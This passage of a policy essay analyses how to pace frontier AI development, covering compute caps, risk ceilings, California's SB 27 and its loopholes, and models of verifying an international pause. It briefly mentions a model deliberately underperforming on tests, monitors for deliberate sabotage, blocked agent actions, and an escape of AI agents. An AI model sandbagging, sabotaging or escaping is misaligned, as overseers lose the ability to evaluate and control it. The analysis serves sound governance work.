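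Governments could also abuse subjective estimates. An official could choose assessors with alarming views to punish a company, or reassuring ones to help it. Lifland and colleagues saw this as the main weakness of the option they favoured. A count of chip-hours is harder to manipulate in this way.

A recent assessment of Anthropic shows what outside experts can currently achieve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had extensive access and could publish its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that evidence had been removed and which conclusions depended on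 it.

Anthropic's reason is a good one, since a report that sped up its rivals would defeat the purpose. But outsiders must still take METR's conclusions largely on trust. Even with full access, researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain, and much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A regulator with a risk ceiling would need to see such evidence itself, and then make a decision that the evidence did not clearly support.

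Amodei's outline comes close to a risk ceiling, though it sets no number. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. The outside evaluators from his first essay would become compulsory. The government could block any release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, following a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed judgements, because people know so little about how to measure the risk. He would rather cap research compute.

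### California's SB 27

On 8 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. From 1 April 2027, it would impose two of the limits above, a cap on the research share of compute and a deployment lag. The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage or the length of the lag. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* and have advised one of its sponsors, so the many weaknesses they list are more credible than their praise.

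The bill applies to developers that have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year. During the lag, they may train and evaluate the new model, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security work, but they may not use it to automate frontier research. The lag starts from the last change to the model's parameters, so an update would restart it.

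Their most serious objection is that both limits cover only models above 10^25 FLOP. A company could do its research with smaller models, and Lifland and colleagues think that a newly trained small model is probably already better than the older, larger models that a lag of several months would allow. Published rates of progress only partly support this. If methods improve sixfold a year, a new model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP would match one trained with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP six months earlier. Methods would have to improve a hundredfold a year for it to match a 10^26 FLOP model from six months earlier.

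However, a small model can also learn from the outputs of a larger one, and progress could become much faster once AI automates more of the research. The exemption would then fail when the lag was most needed. Removing the exemption would be simple, because the $1 billion condition already protects small firms. But that condition has the same flaw, since it counts only spending on models above 10^25 FLOP, and a company that moved its work to smaller models might escape the bill altogether.

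The way the bill measures compute creates another loophole. It counts operations, and each developer may choose how to count them. Suppose company A uses 20 percent of its chips for research with 16-bit numbers and the other 80 percent to serve customers with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast. At equal utilisation, research would then account for

20 / (20 + 2 × 80) ≈ 11 percent

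of its operations. The company would meet a 15 percent cap while using a fifth of its chips for research. Counting chip-hours in a common unit, with published conversion rates, would mostly solve this.

Enforcement would start slowly. Companies would have to publish reports on their models' capabilities, their use of compute and what their employees say about how much AI speeds up their work. But independent verification of these reports would become compulsory only on 1 October 2028, and the regulator could not carry out audits itself before then. That date is 18 months after the cap begins, which is as long as the whole takeoff in the AI Futures Project's full-speed scenario.

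California's attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation, or seek a daily fine of up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. That percentage is also blank. It matters a great deal because a fine of $1 million a day would add less than 1 percent to the costs of Anthropic, which was spending about $110 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

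Start-ups could also use the newest models for AI research without any lag and then sell the results to the large developers. To close this loophole, the lag would have to cover customers too, at least for AI research, and auditors would have to examine how other firms use the models.

Lifland and colleagues' optimistic estimate is that the bill might gain about a year. They fear it will come too late, because one of them thinks there is an even chance that AI will match the best human AI researchers by May 2027. For someone who expects that milestone years later, the slow start is less of a problem, and the percentage left blank matters more.

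Amodei's outline would allow state laws like this one. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says a federal law should mainly set a minimum and states should be free to go further in most areas. He adds that companies should remain liable for harm their carelessness causes, even if they follow the rules. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, but would let federal law replace state laws on ordinary matters such as labelling AI-generated content.

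### Revising a limit

Almost any number in these proposals will be wrong within a year or two. A compute cap has to fall as methods improve, and a cap on the share of compute used for research has to fall as companies acquire more chips. If total compute doubled every six months, a share of 15 percent would have to shrink to 3.75 percent after a year to keep research compute constant. A law that fixed the number and let only the legislature change it would soon be out of date.

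Lifland and colleagues would have the government measure capabilities directly, for example with the Epoch Capabilities Index and some private tests, and adjust companies' compute allocations accordingly. If research goes twice as fast with four times the compute, the adjustment could follow the formula

new share = old share × (target rate ÷ measured rate)².

Suppose the regulator wants capabilities to rise by 7 points a year, but they rise by 14 while research takes 20 percent of compute. The new share would be 20 × (7/14)², or 5 percent. Squaring the ratio makes the result very sensitive to measurement errors, and Epoch AI's estimate for a single model can be uncertain by several points. At the target rate, capabilities would rise by only 3.5 points in six months, so a regulator that adjusted the cap every few months would be reacting mainly to noise. It should wait longer between adjustments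 or use several measures.

Testers would also need access to unreleased models, since a company could otherwise keep its best model private and appear to be slowing down. Even then, a company might deliberately make its model do badly on the tests, or the model might deliberately do badly on its own.

Loosening a limit requires different evidence from tightening it. Falling behind the frontier's actual speed is enough reason to tighten, but a slower rise in capabilities doesn't show that it is safe to go faster. Pachocki's approach is to state in advance what researchers must achieve before companies may cross the next limit. This helps only if the milestone is specific enough that a company could fail to meet it. "A monitor that catches 99 percent of deliberate sabotage in tests designed by outsiders" might be specific enough, but "a better monitor" would not be. In a reply to Davidmanheim,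 Zach Stein-Perlman objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that researchers are unlikely to find a way soon. If that is right, a limit that depends on such evidence becomes an indefinite halt, and companies will press for an easier milestone.

The proposals differ on who could revise the limits. Pachocki would have developers set them jointly, which would draw on the best technical knowledge but leave the decision with companies that profit from a looser limit. Amodei would let a qualified agency lengthen the waiting period. Under SB 27, California's Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of progress in further ways from July 2027, or require companies to devote a minimum amount of compute to safety.

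An agency can act faster than a legislature, so it makes sense to let it tighten a limit at short notice. Tightening a limit by mistake would delay progress by some months, but the mistake could be corrected. Loosening a limit may be impossible to reverse if it lets a company train a model that nobody can control, so it should require published evidence and the agreement of assessors whom the companies did not choose.

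MIRI's draft treaty would put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues want as few countries as possible to have to approve a change, so that the council can respond quickly when a new method makes the old limit too high.

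## Reaching a common policy among companies and countries

If company A gives up its run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP and a rival carries out a similar one, most of the risk remains. A common limit would prevent this, but the rival may have quite different views about how dangerous AI is. Companies and governments can adopt the same rule without resolving every disagreement, though how much they have to resolve depends on what the rule limits.

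### What the parties need to agree on

| Subject of agreement | Example | Can evidence settle a dispute? |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | The run used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, counted by an agreed method | Yes, with access to the records |
| Conditional forecasts | If the run goes ahead, the model will complete the simulated cyberattack 80 percent of the time | Yes, once the model exists |
| Probabilities | The run has a 0.77 percent risk of catastrophe | Hardly |
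| Tolerances | A risk of 0.1 percent is acceptable | No, because it is a choice |

To adopt a compute cap, the parties only have to agree on the level of the cap and on measurements of compute. They can accept that level for different reasons, and one party might just want to save money. A risk ceiling requires much more agreement, because every party also has to accept someone's estimate of the risk.

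Anterola and colleagues propose that companies "harmonise" their safety thresholds by accepting a common minimum and a shared way of measuring it, with any company free to be stricter. Even this limited agreement is difficult, because existing thresholds describe different things. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's "High" threshold concerns what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns how much extra harm the model would cause, so a model could cross OpenAI's without crossing Google DeepMind's. The policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 has no cyber threshold.

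Anterola and colleagues think the OpenAI and Google DeepMind thresholds are close enough for a common minimum. They also think their proposed warning level for automated AI research, a fivefold acceleration lasting three months, fits the wording of all three companies.

Conditional forecasts are useful because people who disagree about whether something will happen can still agree on what to do if it does. Under pacing, as the American think tank IFP defines it, a government would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks, and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move compute and staff into serving customers, developing new applications or making research automation safer. Someone who expects AI to automate its own development next year could support this rule, and so could someone who thinks that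 is decades away and expects the rule never to take effect. They would still have to agree on how to measure the threshold, preferably before they knew who would benefit from a strict reading.

Forecasts about test results also create a track record. A common measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose company A gives a 70 percent chance that a new model will pass a hacking test and company B gives 10 percent. If the model passes, company A scores 0.09 and company B scores 0.81. After a few dozen forecasts, each company would have some evidence about whose predictions to trust. A bad record on hacking tests would be a reason to doubt a company's estimate of the chance of losing control of AI, though a good record doesn't prove that the company can estimate that chance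 well.

### When different estimates lead to the same decision

Suppose companies A and B both accept a risk of at most 0.1 percent, but A uses the risk curve centred on 10^28 FLOP and B uses the one centred on 10^31. Their risk estimates for large runs differ by roughly a factor of ten.

| Size of the run | Company A's estimate | Company B's estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.17 times the frontier | 0.1 percent | 0.006 percent | Both accept |
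| 3 times the frontier | 0.77 percent | 0.057 percent | Company A rejects, company B accepts |
| 10 times the frontier | 1.8 percent | 0.17 percent | Both reject |

Company B would accept a run of up to 5.2 times the frontier, so the two companies could agree to forbid anything larger without discussing whose curve is right. But company A would find this limit far too loose, because it estimates that a run of that size has a risk of 1.2 percent, 12 times its tolerance. Company A could keep to a stricter limit itself, but it would have to persuade company B to give up runs that B considers safe, or offer B something in return.

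The agreement about the tenfold run is also fragile. It disappears if any of the following changes:

- **The shared tolerance.** At 1 percent, company A still rejects the tenfold run but company B accepts it. They agree again above 1.8 percent, when both accept it.
- **One party's tolerance.** If company B alone raises its tolerance to 0.2 percent, it accepts the tenfold run.
- **Confidence in safeguards.** Both curves assume a 10 percent chance that crossing the danger threshold ends in catastrophe. If company B lowers this to 1 percent, its estimate for the tenfold run falls to 0.017 percent, and it would accept a run 316 times the size of the frontier.
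- **The alternative.** If company B counts only the risk it adds, and thinks that a rival's run would cause nine tenths of the risk anyway, its estimate also falls to 0.017 percent.

A binding agreement that bars both companies from carrying out the run can remove the last of these problems, because neither can then argue that the other would do it anyway.

The limit of 5.2 times the frontier is in effective compute, so the number of FLOP it allows would have to fall as methods improved, as with any compute cap.

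### What companies have begun to share

Companies have made the most progress on measurements. Kaplan responded to OpenAI's loss data with Anthropic's own and offered to work on shared measures for pacing. Neither company needed a treaty or a common view of the danger to do this.

Anthropic had already published three other measurements in September. Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, reported the main figures:

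- **AI-led research.** Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1 percent in March, on a scale developed by Epoch AI. It collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.
- **Oversight.** About 30,000 AI agents were working on the main internal platform at any one time. Anthropic screened every action before it took effect, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month.
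- **Compute.** In a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the compute used for AI research went to safety. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12 percent.

The second figure means that Anthropic blocked more than 21,000 actions in a month. An outsider can't tell from this whether the agents rarely attempted dangerous actions or the screening missed most of their attempts. The number of harmful actions that got through would be more informative, but it is much harder to measure.

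Anthropic's compute figure can be roughly compared with Gan's scenario, in which safety receives 5 percent of all compute and capability research receives 50 percent. Safety's share of research compute in that scenario is 5 / 55, or about 9 percent, compared with 6 percent for Anthropic. The real difference may be smaller, because Anthropic classified work as capability research if it helped safety and capabilities equally.

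Wheatley (2026) reports Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and could be an important means of pacing AI development (*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations check these figures and report incidents. OpenAI has promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI systems, and its first disclosure covered six cases.

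Governments share evidence through the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. In it, experts from many countries summarise the research on AI's capabilities and risks without recommending policies. The report gives negotiators the same evidence to start from, though they can still draw different conclusions about the probability of a catastrophe.

Companies need to share several measurements because any single one may not show the main change. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and thought the use of AI in research was the most likely explanation. Two companies that shared only the sizes of their training runs could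 have missed this acceleration.

### Do published risk estimates help?

Some people hope that published estimates of catastrophic risk will create the political will for a limit on scaling. If a company admits that its next model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, a minister has to explain why the government allows it. People can also compare the estimate with the risk limits for aircraft and nuclear plants, which makes the risk easier to grasp.

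There is little evidence that risk estimates help companies and countries agree on a common policy. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter gathered more than 1,300 signatures without giving any probability. Rival countries have also reached agreements without a shared estimate of disaster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives the examples of nuclear arms limits, the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Paris Agreement on greenhouse gases. All relied on terms that the parties could check.

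Publishing many estimates could weaken political will. Serious people's estimates of the risk from AI range from well below 1 percent to above 90 percent, so a government can find one to support almost any policy.

Companies may also adjust their estimates to suit their interests. METR compared the public risk report that Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data. According to Chan and Huamani, METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This doesn't prove that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, and METR warned that its own estimate might be too high, because the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Still, outsiders would not have known about the difference without METR's access.

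Even modestly understating a risk could break an agreement. Company B estimates the risk of the tenfold run at 0.17 percent. If it reported a figure about 40 percent lower, the run would meet the 0.1 percent tolerance, and the two companies would no longer agree to reject it. Such estimates are so uncertain that nobody could prove company B had cheated.

Parties can also exaggerate the risk. A leading company may do so to obtain rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, and a country that is behind may do so to make the leader stop. A common policy is therefore safer if it depends mainly on measurements that several parties can check. Published risk estimates can inform the choice of a limit, especially when they come from assessors with no stake in the result, but they are a poor test of whether a party has complied.

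### A rival country that keeps going

A government can force its own companies to accept a limit, but it can't force a foreign rival. Gan models two countries, a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader:

follower's speed = own research + δ × gap.

The gap is the difference in capability, and δ is the share of it that copying closes each month. When the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it slows down as it approaches the leader. If its own research continues at a constant speed, it catches up after

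ln(1 + u) / δ months,

where u is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment the leader halts. If u is 3.9 and δ is 0.133, this comes to about 12 months, twice the original lead. In the full model, where more chips and better models speed up the follower's research, copying closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and initially provides 81 percent of the follower's progress.

Gan got the 81 percent by working backwards from the AI Futures Project's figure of 12 months, and nobody has measured it. In the constant-speed version, an eight-month lead would imply that copying provides 58 percent of the follower's progress, and a four-month lead would imply 94 percent.

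The leader can use these 12 months for safety research without losing its lead. Doing so lowers the global probability of catastrophe to 29 percent, from 80 percent when both countries race. Other kinds of restraint can increase the risk. A risk ceiling for the leader's companies raises the global risk to 97 percent, and making them wait before using new models in research raises it to 87 percent. Both policies mainly slow the leader late in the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous. The follower then gets close to the leader, with equally dangerous models and weaker safety research. Fixing the leader's capability research at 5 percent of compute and its safety research at 25 percent spreads the delay more evenly and lowers the global risk to 41 percent.

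The leader can also gain time by making its methods harder to copy. Halving the rate of copying lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it only to 13.3 months. Protecting research secrets may therefore help more than restricting the supply of chips, at least in this model. Such secrecy conflicts with proposals to make companies publish more of their research, unless the published work is of little use for building stronger models.

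If both countries pause for 12 months, the risk is 27 percent, barely lower than when only the leader pauses. But a joint pause can last longer, and the risk falls to 7 percent with a 24-month pause and 2.3 percent with a 36-month pause. These figures apply only if the danger ends for both countries as soon as one of them completes the takeoff, perhaps because its AI can protect everyone. If the follower's takeoff instead continues to the end, a 24-month pause leaves a risk of 79 percent.

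### Why an agreement can run out of time

During a joint pause, neither country may improve its models, so the gap between them stays the same. In Gan's model, however, both keep acquiring chips, and their compute doubles every six months. That is fourfold a year, about the rate at which You finds that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing. A follower that broke the agreement later would have more chips and would catch up faster:

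| Start of the secret advance | Months needed to catch the leader |
|---|---|
| Beginning of the pause | 12 |
| After 12 months | 8.61 |
| After 24 months | 5.74 |

Suppose inspectors need ten months to discover a secret project. They would discover one started at the beginning of the pause in time for the leader to respond, but one started a year later only after the follower had overtaken the leader.

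Gan gives each possible outcome an invented value to find out how long both countries would want to keep the agreement. Each value combines the chance of survival, control over AI and the cost of development.

| Outcome for one country | Value |
|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| It advances secretly and gets away with it | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

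Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a secret project, and w the number of months in which exposure still comes early enough. The chance of getting away with cheating is then e^(−m × w). If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up in a race. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

e^(−m × w) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−m × w)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5.

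This requires m × w to be at least ln(2.2 / 1.5), or 0.383.

Monitoring also costs money. In the example, each country pays 27 × m for it and gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it will pay for an m of at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a w of 6.89 months. After 18.9 months, the follower could catch up in less time than this, and the monitoring needed to deter it would cost more than the agreement is worth.

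| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries want to cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They never start |
| The leader needs two months to restart after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | They never start |

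The planned pause in these examples lasts 36 months. By month 31.8, a follower who began to cheat would have too little time left to catch up before the scheduled restart. Halving the cost of monitoring would therefore be enough to keep the agreement in place for almost the whole pause.

Deterrence in this sense is weaker than most governments would want. A product of 0.383 means a 32 percent chance of discovering a secret project in time, so a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10 percent at the beginning of the pause would require an m of ln(10) / 12, or 0.19 a month. Each country would then pay about 5.2 for monitoring to gain 1.5. Monitoring would have to become about three and a half times cheaper before countries accepted it.

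The dates also depend on how dangerous the governments think a race would be. In Gan's example, a race has a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. If the chance is 80 percent, as in the full scenario, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even after catching the follower cheating. The follower knows this, so the threat of a restart doesn't deter it. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and cooperation then lasts until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where development at full speed has a 25 percent risk, cooperation is worth so little that it ends almost immediately.

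Another doubtful assumption is that overtaking the paused leader is a decisive victory. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader's frozen models, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still completes the takeoff first. The follower gains only if it can use its temporary lead, for example to disable the leader's data centres.

The figure of 18.9 months is thus not a forecast of how long a treaty would last, though the mechanism behind it is more convincing. As long as stocks of chips keep growing, a secret project becomes faster every month, and monitoring that was adequate at first becomes insufficient. In the model, an agreement that also stopped the growth of compute would remove this effect. Otherwise, the parties should expect to tighten their inspections as the pause goes on.

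### What inspectors can check

Counting chips is the most natural starting point because a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry that tracks each chip from factory to owner, with checks on buyers and on the chips' location after sale. Inspectors could compare the factories' output with the chips they find in declared data centres.

Small errors in counting chips would matter. Suppose a country has the equivalent of 5 million H100 chips and inspectors can account for all but 1 percent of them. The missing 50,000 chips, at 40 percent utilisation, could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 58 days.

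Inspectors could look for hidden data centres by monitoring electricity use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of monitoring or restricting chips and rates coarse power monitoring as usable now. Infrared images can also reveal the heat from an undeclared site. But neither method can distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and no published study reports how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

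Software can examine patterns of power use, network traffic and chip activity inside a declared data centre. In tests where nobody tried to deceive it, such software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy. Even at that accuracy, it could produce many false alarms. If 10 of 10,000 jobs were secret training runs and the software classified 95 percent of each group correctly, it would flag 9 or 10 of the secret runs along with about 500 innocent jobs. Inspectors would have to investigate more than 50 alarms for each violation they found. Detection would be harder if a country disguised its training, and researchers have not systematically tested the software against such attempts.

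A chip that counted its own operations would give better evidence. One design scatters 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. Each block lets the chip run only while there is an unused allowance, and together the blocks would take up about half a percent of an H100's transistors. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. The H100 already has counters for operations, but its makers intended them for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them.

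Neither of the new designs has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years before enough of the new chips are in use. If work began in January 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Throughout the review, Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the furthest from being ready. Other countries are also learning to make advanced chips, so a rule that depends on a few manufacturers may not work for long.

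No chip is completely safe from a determined government with a good laboratory. Ansari therefore recommends chips that reveal tampering, like the seals that international nuclear inspectors use. A country could break into such a chip but could not hide that it had done so.

All of these methods become less effective as training a model of a given capability takes less compute. At 40 percent utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 100 days on about 29,000 H100 chips. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, about 800 chips could produce the same capability in the same time two years later. If each chip, with its cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the power needed falls from 40 megawatts to about 1 megawatt, which is about as much as many ordinary factories use. The 50,000 missing chips in the earlier example could do the equivalent run in less than two days.

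This makes chip counts most useful early in an agreement. They also remain useful as long as the most dangerous models need very large clusters, even if weaker ones don't. An agreement that lasted many years would also need something like the ban on algorithmic research in MIRI's draft treaty.

### What governments and companies have promised

Several declarations in the autumn of 2026 addressed the dangers of advanced AI. The table compares them with Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*.

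| Document | Parties | Commitment | Limit on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, 29 September | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Four layers of safety controls and audits | None |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | None |
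| UN secretary-general's appeal, 23 November | None yet | Countries should develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year | None yet |
| Plan A | The United States and China, if they adopt it | A verified pause from 2035 to 2040 | No development beyond the level of top human experts during the pause |

Signatories of the Paris Call mainly promise to share information. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the call contains no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. António Guterres asked for negotiations and set a date, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026), but his appeal is not binding.

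Shared incident alerts would still be useful because countries that learned promptly about events like the escape of OpenAI's agents could test their risk estimates against the same facts. The alerts would be more useful if the parties agreed on which incidents to report, since a company that decides for itself which incidents are serious can leave out embarrassing ones.

Plan A is the only one of the four that would restrict how capable AI may become. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, then pause development from 2035 to 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Training could take place only in audited clusters, and both sides would make their research transparent. The two governments would therefore have to agree on measurements and a capability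 limit, but they could sign the plan while disagreeing about the probability of catastrophe.

Plan A's pause would last 60 months, almost twice as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's example with cheap monitoring. The comparison is imperfect, because the pause in that example starts at a lower level of AI capability and lasts only 36 months. Still, it suggests that Plan A would need limits on new chips, or inspections that become much faster and cheaper over time. The schedule leaves time to develop some of the tools, since chips that count their own operations could be in wide use by 2035 if work began soon.

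The earlier date is more of a problem. One of the project's researchers thinks there is an even chance that AI will match the best human AI researchers by May 2027. If it does, companies or governments would have to slow development substantially before the 2029 agreement existed, using only the measurements and inspections available now.
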